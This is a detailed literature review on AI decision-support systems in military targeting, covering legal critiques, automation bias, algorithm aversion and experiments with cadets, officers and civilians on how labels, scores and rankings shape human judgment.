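Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, criticise the "perceived benignity" of these systems. They argue that debate has concentrated on autonomous weapons, while people have treated decision-support systems as tools that add to human decision-making without influencing it. Using reports on the IDF as a case study, they also argue that such systems increasingly help identify, select and nominate targets, and could constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that matter legally. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) likewise warns that decision support can "degrade rather than augment" human judgment.

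Believing a tool is harmless has practical effects if it leads armies to test it less. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* summarises an article in which the lawyer Taylor Woodcock argues that software applications probably face less scrutiny than autonomous weapons, and far fewer obstacles to deployment. One can check this by comparing the tests and approvals that armed forces require for each. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, does not cover decision-support systems.

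Dorsey and Bo largely agree with the defenders that the software operates early in the targeting cycle. The defenders find this reassuring because many checks follow. But the early phase is also when the analyst makes the inference that the later checks start from. Measuring how much the software constrains her requires knowing which candidates she would have nominated without it. Knowing that most nominations began as software suggestions isn't enough, because the suggestions may have been good. Testing analysts and software together would be more informative. If Dorsey and Bo are right, such tests should reveal mistakes that no one would expect from the software's accuracy score or the written procedure.

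### Numbers in place of judgment

Another argument against neutrality is that putting a number on something changes how people reason about it. This matters especially for the legal rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule contains no formula, so a commander has to judge each case in good faith. Civilian harm includes injuries and damage to homes as well as deaths.

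Critics trace the problem to the Vietnam War, when US forces used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure their progress in villages by factors such as enemy presence and government control. The scores looked scientific but relied on subjective reports, and some people manipulated the data. The mistake of treating whatever is hard to measure as unimportant became known as the McNamara fallacy, after Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary at the time. US forces later adopted software for estimating civilian harm that often left out factors such as secondary explosions.

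US forces also used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher-level approval. It was supposed to determine only who had to approve a strike. The worry is anchoring, the tendency to judge relative to the first number one sees. If the cut-off is ten, an estimate of eight may feel acceptable, although the law might forbid killing even one civilian for a minor target. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018, but critics expect AI to strengthen the same habit by producing more numbers faster.

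An experimenter could test for anchoring by giving two groups of officers identical strike files with different cut-offs, five for one group and thirty for the other. If the cut-off only determines who approves the strike, both groups should make the same judgments about whether the harm is excessive. Real records would be harder to interpret. Many estimates just below the cut-off could mean that planners had understated the harm, or that they had switched to smaller bombs to get under the cut-off, which would be a good result.

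The history shows that bad numbers could mislead an army before AI existed, but not that unaided judgment would have done better. Estimates can also expose a commander's assumptions so that others can challenge them. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization*, a book chapter, argues that AI is likely to make some of the vaguer elements of targeting law more objective. That could help with questions of fact, such as how many people live in a building, but commanders would still have to judge how many deaths are too many.

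Wood and Rebera agree with the critics that some of what matters can't be put into rules or numbers. They write that a system may correctly identify enemy fighters and still miss morally important reasons not to attack them. But they are more optimistic about the people using such systems. In their example, software wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an operator reviews the footage, sees no weapon and avoids a tragedy. This depends on her having the footage, the time to watch it and enough confidence to overrule the software.

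### Agency shared between people and machines

Bode objects to the idea that people simply use AI as a tool. She defines agency as the capacity to make choices and act, and argues that it becomes "distributed" when people work with AI. It then arises from how people and machines interact and doesn't belong wholly to either. She places forms of interaction on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human judgment to those that leave more for the machine's output.

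Armed forces often assume that they can give machines the tasks machines do best, leave the rest to people and get the benefits of both. Bode argues that this division of work can create new weaknesses, because people are bad at staying alert while they supervise a machine. She also objects that talk of a "human in the loop" draws attention to the final approval and away from earlier steps such as preparing the data. A Palantir representative told Janes, a defence publication, about a setup near the machine end of her spectrum, in which the pilot would only need to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile.

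Palantir itself made a related point in evidence to a British parliamentary committee, saying that nobody can judge an AI capability in isolation because "autonomy in one instance might feed into a human decision in the next". The company drew no conclusion about distributed agency, but its point is hard to reconcile with judging a tool only by who gives the final approval.

Wood and Rebera would presumably reject the idea that the software acts, but Bode's argument doesn't depend on that idea. Its practical claim is that the outcome depends on the combination of software, user and working conditions, and that you can't predict it just by knowing who has formal authority.

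The general idea of distributed agency is hard to refute, because any result fits somewhere on the spectrum. It becomes testable once someone specifies the working practices. Suppose two units use identical software and approval rules. Analysts in one unit read the raw reports and write down a view before they see the score, while those in the other start from the ranked list. Bode's account suggests that the units will nominate different targets. If they nominate the same ones, the order of work made no difference in that case. If they differ, a defender of the tool's neutrality could say that this proves his point about human rules, but he would then have to admit that, under some rules, the tool changes judgment beyond what its evidence warrants. Bode recommends that armed forces map such practices and track whether the balance is shifting towards the machine. That would require records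 of, for example, how long analysts spend on each candidate and how often they reject one.

### A longer list of correct targets

In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) summarises an argument he developed with the legal scholar Yuval Shany. Unlike the earlier arguments, it doesn't involve error or undue influence. The law of war doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and attack all the targets they lawfully could. Software that finds targets much faster weakens that last limit.

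In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human process finds 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system produces 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. The proportionality rule offers little protection against this growth, because commanders apply it to each attack separately. If an army expects each strike to kill two civilians, the expected total is 200 deaths for 100 strikes and 10,000 for 5,000 strikes, even if every target is correct and every strike is lawful by itself.

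Whether a longer target list leads to more strikes depends on what was limiting the number of attacks. If an army has more known targets than bombs or aircraft, a longer list may change only which ones it attacks first. It could even let the commander pick targets with fewer civilians nearby. So if the argument is right, strikes will increase most where a shortage of known targets had limited them, and armies will start attacking targets they previously considered too minor to pursue. Shereshevsky expects the danger to be greatest where hostility is intense and other reasons for restraint are weak. He acknowledges that this part of his work is theoretical, and that nobody knows whether states in such conflicts would cause much less destruction without the software.

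As remedies, he and Shany consider presuming that a strike assisted by such software is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allowing such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that stricter rules might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. A fixed threshold also conflicts with the argument about quantification, because officers could come to regard that number of deaths as normal.

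### The belief that machines are objective

Most of these criticisms, apart from the argument about longer lists, would be stronger with an explanation of why a trained analyst might trust software too much. One proposed explanation is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a machine is more objective and accurate than a person. Suppose a colleague tells an analyst that a building is a weapons store. She may wonder whether he is tired or has a grudge against the owner. Those doubts may not occur to her if the same claim comes from a computer, and she would then check less, even though the computer may have been trained on that colleague's labels.

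The machine heuristic is a belief that might cause automation bias, which is a pattern of behaviour. Time pressure or fear of blame could cause the same behaviour in someone who distrusts the software. If the heuristic influences people, they should accept the same recommendation more often when they believe it came from software rather than a person. The difference should be largest among those who consider machines objective, and it should shrink when they learn how people chose the labels and thresholds. Describing a tool as neutral might also make people check it less, which would give it more influence over their judgments and make the description less accurate. A later section covers experiments on labels and framing.

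The opposite effect is also plausible, because people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as Shereshevsky notes they are in targeting. He criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming automation bias without evidence. Argument alone cannot show how large any of these effects is. The reasoning for the machine heuristic would be the same whether undue trust in software might lead analysts to approve one extra wrong target in a thousand or one in five. In an experiment that Shereshevsky ran with two colleagues, people approved strikes less readily if a decision-support system had supplied the intelligence than if human officers had.

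## Experiments on whether people follow target recommendations

Military accidents have come from trusting software too much and from trusting it too little. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In both, the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles failed, and standard practice favoured the automatic settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

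Researchers can't tell from accidents which mistake is more common, because nobody counts the times people used the software well. In experiments they can count them, at least for the task they set. Most use what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the judge-advisor framework, in which a participant answers a question, gets advice and answers again. The researchers then count how often people change their answer to match the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that a round can't be used to measure reliance if the first answer already agrees with the advice, because the participant may have reached the same view alone. Changing an answer isn't necessarily an error either, since the advice may be good.

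### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants played the operator of an armed drone. The researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinion was random, and it disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, regardless of who was right.

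In the first experiment, with 135 students in a laboratory, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 Americans online, they did so in 67.3%. When the robot agreed with them, almost everyone kept their answer. Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time in the laboratory and 65.0% online, but after the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3%. In their decisions about the missile, participants went against their own first identification in 61.9% of disagreements in the laboratory and 66.7% online, although by then the robot had stated its opinion twice.

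The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room influenced people no more than a projection of it did. People changed 65.1% of their identifications in response to a box that only posted its verdicts as text, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. Because the effect depended so little on a humanlike appearance, the result is more relevant to a target list on a screen.

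Switching to the robot's answer could be reasonable for a participant who thought the robot was more accurate. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and believes the robot is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the robot is about 63% [0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7)], so she should switch. If the robot is really right only half the time, the chance is 30% and she should keep her answer. Online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.8 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, and those who thought it more capable switched more. Their mistake was therefore mostly in what they believed about the robot. They had little reason for that belief, because although the robot had told them it was built for such images but could make mistakes, and had agreed with them in a practice round, they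 never learned whether it was right.

Participants were less willing to change their answer if they had first identified civilians than if they had first identified enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire, which would be mildly reassuring. But they stress that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. The experiments also had no group that took advice from a human, so they can't show whether people were deferring to a machine or would have deferred to anybody.

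### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn compared AI advice with human advice in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of the real rounds, participants then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing, and decided at random whether its advice would be right.

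Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, how often they switched depended on their background in AI, which the researchers measured with quiz questions and questions about programming, everyday use of AI and exposure to the subject. In a statistical model that holds other traits constant, people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with some background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. On this account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little think they understand it, and people who know a lot have learned how it fails.

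The 20%, 25% and 16% count every change of answer, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't establish that "a little knowledge brings the most over-reliance", as the finding is usually put. People who switch more often may be making more mistakes or correcting more. The share of switches that were improvements is more informative. Among people who had done badly during practice, about half of the switches prompted by AI were improvements for those with the least background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most. Knowledge of AI was therefore associated with better choices about when to switch, at least among people who were poor at the task.

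The upper end of the curve, including the model's 16% estimate, is also based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 got both quiz questions fully right.

Machines had no general advantage over people as advisers. Participants switched most often on the human analyst's advice when the advisers were well tested, but more often on the AI's advice when the advisers were still in testing. This fits poorly with the machine heuristic, the idea that people assume a computer is more objective than a person. The heuristic seems to have helped the AI only when neither adviser had been well tested.

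### Cadets compared with civilians

Three years later, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to people who will have to make such decisions in their work. They invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and 236 completed it in May 2025. The researchers compared them with all 702 civilians in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

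The study tested for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%. On the face of it, attending West Point roughly halved the rate of following wrong advice but had little effect on the rate of rejecting correct advice.

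The paper also gives a second pair of figures for following wrong advice, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These are about twice as high as the first pair because they leave out the rounds in which the advice was right. The first pair seems to cover every easy round with AI advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there would be about 524 such rounds, close to the 516 the paper counts. The advice would have been right in about half of them, so nobody could have followed wrong advice there. Twenty mistakes in 516 rounds is 3.9%, while twenty in 258 is 7.8%. The second pair comes from a model that uses only the 870 easy rounds with wrong AI advice and complete data, and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. It is therefore the better measure of how often wrong advice misled people. The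 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The same counting problem is more serious for the 45%. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of trials is about twice what that would produce. If half the trials had correct advice, a 45% rejection rate across all trials would mean that people rejected correct advice about nine times out of ten. More likely, the measure includes people who were right from the start. Suppose 100 cadets get correct advice, 77 of them have already given the correct answer, and half of the other 23 refuse to change. The measure would record 88 or 89 cases of algorithm aversion, though only 11 or 12 people had rejected anything. Kahn and colleagues partly acknowledge this, writing that their measure can't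 fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The 45% is therefore poor evidence that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

Cadets also responded more than civilians to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group responded significantly differently to an AI adviser than to a human one. The paper's summary tables show overall switching rates about twice as high as these figures, without explanation, though the ratio between the groups is similar. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description.

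Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training made the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and they scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge and were more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people. But the study had no group of untrained cadets, so the difference could equally come from whom West Point admits or which cadets answered the course director's email. In the researchers' model, AI background didn't predict who would follow wrong advice. The two groups were also surveyed in different years, the civilians in 2022, and by 2025 many people had seen a chatbot make things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is right, but people's trust in an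 AI's opinion about the aircraft may still have changed since 2022. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the model doesn't adjust for country.

### Labels on video of a possible attacker

An Australian team found that image-recognition labels had no detectable effect on participants' decisions to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner with a remotely controlled weapon, protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In 12 clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared and produced a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone, and the participant had to shoot or hold fire. Some clips had correct labels of the kind that image-recognition software puts on a screen, some had wrong labels, and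 others had none.

The first 54 participants saw clear video. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected that the weapons had been too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the video for another 27 participants. The labels still had no statistically significant effect. In one breakdown of the clear-video results, participants decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones. With blurred video, participants did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones.

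Finding no significant effect does not show that there was no effect, especially with only 27 participants. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports the same experiments more fully. For a man in military clothing with a rifle in the blurred video, it estimates an 87% chance of a correct decision with a wrong label and 70% with no label. That difference would matter a great deal in a real operation, but the experiment was too small to distinguish it from chance. The results do count against a very large effect like the one Holbrook and colleagues found.

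Participants thought the labels had some influence on them. After clips with wrong labels, they reported in 34.2% of responses in the clear round and 45.2% in the blurred round that the labels had affected their decision negatively. Many also said they stopped trusting the software once they saw it make a mistake, which was reasonable because about half the labels were wrong.

### Why the results differ

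The reported rates differ partly because the studies use different denominators. The 58% and 67% for the robot are shares of the rounds in which it disagreed with the participant. The 23% in the nine-country survey is a share of all rounds with advice. About half of that advice would have agreed with the participant anyway, so the figure corresponds to at most about 46% of disagreements. The West Point figures can be converted to a comparable rate by assuming that participants did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, where cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. Wrong AI advice would then have changed a correct answer about 11% of the time for cadets and 35% for civilians. These conversions are rough, but the rates still range from about two thirds to one in ten, which leaves that spread and the Australian result to explain.

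The experiments differed in several ways at once:

| Study | Could participants check the answer? | Time to decide | When advice came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | No, the marked photograph had gone | No limit | After a first answer |
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | In the easy rounds, by comparing shapes | 10 or 7 seconds | After a first answer |
| Dobos and colleagues | Usually, by watching the video | About 20 seconds | During the video |

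Participants' ability to check the answer best fits the pattern of results. In the drone experiment, the symbol had vanished and participants had only a shaky memory of it. In the Australian experiment, participants could look at the man's hands and see when the object plainly didn't match its label. Warnings can't explain the difference, because the robot said it was fallible and the Australian researchers also told participants that labels could be wrong. A warning probably does little for people who can't catch the mistake.

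This explanation needs one correction, because the Australian participants were often wrong. In one set of clips, the camera had an odd shape. When a man in military clothing had a wrong label, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was only 32% if he held the camera, compared with 94% if he held the rifle. In the blurred round, 51% of all decisions on that set of clips were wrong. Correct labels could have prevented many errors, but participants still seem to have relied on what they thought they saw. They also remained confident when they were wrong. In the drone experiment, by contrast, the students who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100, and those who changed it had rated theirs at 49. Whether people follow a recommendation may therefore depend on whether they feel able to judge for themselves, and they can be mistaken about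 that.

In intelligence work, then, the same analyst might rely on software very differently from one question to the next. She can check the image and reject the software's output if it places a building on the wrong street. But when the software labels that building a command post, the image may contain nothing to contradict the label, and she is closer to the position of someone trying to remember a symbol.

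Skill probably matters too, though the evidence is mixed. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got every one right. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in teaching, also found that online participants over-relied on AI suggestions more than tutors did. The civilians compared with the West Point cadets scored 52% on the aircraft task in practice rounds with no time limit, about what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their answer. However, practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice in the West Point model, and the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores. But the practice test had only five questions with two possible answers each, so someone guessing would get at least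 three right half the time. Adjusting for such a crude score would remove only part of a real difference in skill.

Time pressure, the factor that most worries critics of targeting software, explains less than one might expect. Participants in the drone experiment had unlimited time to answer and were the most easily swayed. In the nine-country survey, the harder rounds raised switching by only about 3.5 percentage points, and those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the increase can't be attributed to time pressure alone. But several of the Australians said that the clips felt slow and gave them no sense of urgency, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think this may have made them rely on the labels less. None of the teams varied only the amount of time people had, which would be needed to isolate its effect.

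The timing of the advice is harder to interpret. The largest effect appeared in an experiment where people had already committed to an answer, which might be expected to make them resist advice. A first answer doesn't stop people from following advice if they have little confidence in that answer, though it may stop others. An analyst who opens a ranked list sees the software's ranking before she has formed a view, and three of these four studies didn't test that situation. The Australian study did show labels while people were still deciding, but in a task where they had something better to rely on.

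High stakes may make people less willing to follow an AI's recommendations. Another military study found strong algorithm aversion, especially when expected collateral damage was high, according to its abstract as quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

### Working analysts, better tools and missed targets

None of the four studies recruited participants as working intelligence analysts. The closest were officers in training, and Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). Analysts know more about their subject than students do about blurred symbols, which should make them harder to mislead. They also work long shifts, have superiors waiting for an answer and can ask a colleague. It is hard to say how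 these differences would balance out. None of the studies tested whether people check more carefully when they feel responsible for the outcome, a question discussed in a later section.

The advice in these experiments was also unusually bad. The researchers scripted it rather than generating it with software, and it was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing on a question with two answers. The experiments can therefore test whether people follow a worthless tool, but not whether they would do better or worse with one that is right nine times in ten, when following it would usually be wise but would sometimes lead them into error. Better tools may make those errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly very accurate than with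 automation whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has used a good system for six months has also had much longer to learn to trust it than the volunteers, who had between ten and twelve rounds.

Finally, all these studies examined how people responded to advice they received. None properly tested for errors of omission, such as overlooking a weapons store that the software did not flag. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors in the aircraft task because participants who got no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The Australian clips without labels came closer to testing for them, but an unlabelled screen looked as though no software was running. An analyst with a target list, by contrast, knows that the software has searched the whole district and may assume that it has ruled out any building it did not flag. To test that, researchers would have to give people more images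 than they could examine, leave some of the important ones unflagged, and count how many of these they went back to look at.

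## Experiments on how labels, rankings and explanations change judgment

An analyst may see the same intelligence attributed to software or to a colleague, and shown as a verdict alone, as a score or with the underlying reports. Researchers can measure how much these differences affect the analyst's judgment by keeping the content fixed and changing only the presentation.

### Software or an intelligence officer

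*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system that a military uses in targeting, then asked participants whether they would approve strikes in simulated scenarios. Some participants saw intelligence from the system, and others saw it from human officers.

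As noted earlier, participants were more willing to approve strikes on the officers' information, especially when expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap. According to the slightly more cautious wording of the abstract, which Schneier on Security reproduces, "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

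On balance, participants preferred people to AI. The project plan, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, had left the outcome open. Decision-makers might defer to AI because of its "perceived objectivity and efficiency", as the machine heuristic predicts, or prefer people because of AI's limitations and doubts about accountability.

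The larger gap at high collateral damage could arise because officers want more certainty before approving those strikes, even if their trust in machines stays the same. Suppose an officer thinks a human report is 90% likely to be right and a software report 80%. For a strike on an isolated hut she wants to be 70% sure, so she would approve it on either report. For a strike next to a block of flats she wants to be 85% sure, so she would approve it only on the human report.

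A lower approval rate also does not show that officers examined the strikes more carefully. Suppose that 80 of 100 strike files are sound and 20 contain a serious mistake. Officers who believe that people compiled the files approve 90% of each kind, or 72 sound files and 18 mistaken ones. Officers who believe that software compiled them approve only 70 files, and that total could arise in two ways. If they are simply more reluctant to approve any strike, they approve 56 sound files and 14 mistaken ones, so one in five approved files still contains a serious mistake. If they have looked harder, they might approve 68 sound files and 2 mistaken ones.

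An officer can prefer human sources and still show automation bias. If she trusts her colleagues far too much, she can trust software less than she trusts them but still more than its reliability justifies.

Experiments with other people have produced different label effects. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. On average, they moved 50% of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 35% if they thought it came from another participant. In a different experiment, 88% of people preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than a stranger's, but only 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own.

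Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of a similar experiment. On average, the researchers predicted that people would rely less on the algorithm than on a person, but people had relied on the algorithm more. This error is a reason for caution about confident predictions of deference, including the prediction that analysts will accept whatever a computer proposes without checking it.

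Another of these experiments included 70 US national-security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors. They and 301 members of the public estimated the man's weight and forecast three events, including whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack. Members of the public again relied more on advice from the algorithm than on advice from people. The professionals heavily discounted both, so their behaviour isn't evidence of a particular aversion to machines. The weight advice was only one pound off, so ignoring it would almost certainly have made an estimate worse. The forecasting advice is harder to judge. It put the chance of cyber sanctions at 12%, and a government then imposed them, but one event can't show whether 12% was a bad estimate.

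Whether people prefer AI or human judgment may depend as much on who the human is as on the AI. In the weight experiment, the alternative to the algorithm was another participant with no special skill. The Israeli participants compared software with intelligence officers, whose job is to produce such reports. Findings that people prefer AI and that they prefer humans could therefore both be true.

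People's opinion of advice can also differ from how they use it. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 experimental studies from medicine, finance, defence and other fields. In one, by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from AI, yet followed it anyway. In another, by Duan and colleagues, 45 people worked with an AI on reconnaissance photographs. Participants tended to carry over trust from one AI system to the next, which people rarely do with human colleagues. An analyst who has come to trust a translation tool might therefore carry some of that trust over to a targeting tool that nobody has tested properly.

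### A verdict, a score or a breakdown

Wrong automated suggestions can mislead even professional image readers. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing an AI's suggested grade. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy less among the most experienced radiologists, from 82% to 46%, than among the least experienced, from about 80% to 20%. Bond and colleagues found a similar pattern when 30 doctors read electrocardiograms alongside an automated diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from 85% to 42% among cardiology trainees and from 86% to 27% among the other doctors. Radiologists are closer to imagery analysts than are the students and online volunteers in most of the military experiments.

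Software can give a probability in place of a verdict, so that the user knows when to be careful. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with 1,501 Americans, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up and earned money for accuracy. They saw each statement beside an estimate of the probability that it was true, produced by GPT-4o, a leading AI model in 2024. The researchers had adjusted the probabilities to match how often such statements were true, and told participants so.

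Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the software put the chance that it was true at 100% than when it put the chance at 50%. This could be a sensible way to save effort for doubtful cases. But participants also followed the software too little. Whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had adopted its answer. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in their own information. About 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

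People can therefore check less and still defer too little. So a very short review in targeting is not proof that the analyst deferred to the machine, though people often argue that it is. It limits what she could have found out, but she may have spent those seconds overruling the software on a hunch.

In a second round, Agarwal and colleagues compared five ways of combining people and software:

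| What people saw from the software | Who decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share of true statements | People | 68.9% |
| The exact probability | People | 72.3% |
| One of three rounded probabilities | People | 72.5% |
| The exact probability | Software if confident, otherwise people | 74.9% |
| Only the average for the uncertain cases | Software if confident, otherwise people | 74.7% |

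The three-level display did as well as exact probabilities, which suggests that designers can simplify a score without much loss. But the display gave each level as a percentage (24%, 57% or 81%), so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to a red box or the words "high confidence".

The two best arrangements let the software decide whenever it was confident. This result does not carry over easily to targeting. The researchers counted both kinds of error equally, but bombing a home is usually far worse than missing a weapons store. Another reason for caution is that the software's probabilities were accurate and participants learned the right answer after each statement. If a target system is often confident and wrong, displaying its confidence will direct analysts' attention away from the cases they need to check.

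Whether a plain recommendation works better than a probability depends partly on what the user knows that the software does not. Agarwal and colleagues discuss a study by Dreyfuss and Hoong in which participants had only part of the information available to the AI, and a recommended answer worked better for them than a full probability. In the fact-checking experiment, where people could find evidence of their own, Agarwal and colleagues found that showing the full probability worked best. An analyst who can read only what is already in the system is like Dreyfuss and Hoong's participants, and her review may add little. An analyst who can call the officer who runs the informant is more like the fact-checkers, and a recommendation without a probability would not show her how much the officer's information might change the assessment.

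A single score can also discourage checking. Kupfer and colleagues, whose work Romeo and Conti review, gave 93 people a dashboard for choosing job candidates. It showed either one overall score or separate scores for education, skills and personality. People with the single score examined the candidates less thoroughly, although their choices were no worse. On a target list, separate scores for a building's identity, function and present use would at least show an analyst when the software's confidence is high for the address but low for who is inside.

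### Where an item appears, and what is missing

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes an AI that highlights one building while aircraft are running low on fuel. He worries that such software determines which options a commander considers. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but a ranked list could have the same effect, because an item's rank affects whether anyone gets to it before time runs out.

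People's attention can fall over a series of items. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' greenhouse-gas tables. Participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Practice may explain some of the drop. Everyone also saw the same first three tables, so those tables may have taken longer to read. If analysts speed up in the same way on a list sorted by score, they will spend the least time on the candidates with the weakest evidence.

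A sorted list also puts the software's best results first. According to Romeo and Conti, Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more mistakes. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underrated it. An analyst who starts with twenty strong candidates might therefore trust the software too much by the time she reaches the doubtful ones.

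Beck and colleagues found no such effect. They made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the remaining seven. They suggest that people either already had firm beliefs about AI or judged each figure afresh. Researchers could test for the effect in target lists by giving two groups of analysts the same candidates, one group in order of score and the other in random order, and counting how many planted errors each group catches.

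The radiology studies also provide some of the evidence on errors of omission that the military experiments lack. In Dratsch's study, the more experienced radiologists were less likely to accept a suggestion that wrongly raised the risk category, but radiologists at every level of experience made errors of omission about equally often. In five experiments on finding objects in images, Matzen and colleagues found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm. A false alarm gives the user a particular spot to examine, while a missed target could be anywhere in the image or, for an analyst, anywhere in the district.

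### When explanations help

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations, which many proposals for safer targeting software call for, often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, for example, gave 92 radiologists heatmaps that marked the parts of a mammogram behind the AI's suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they encouraged overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the marked areas and neglected others.

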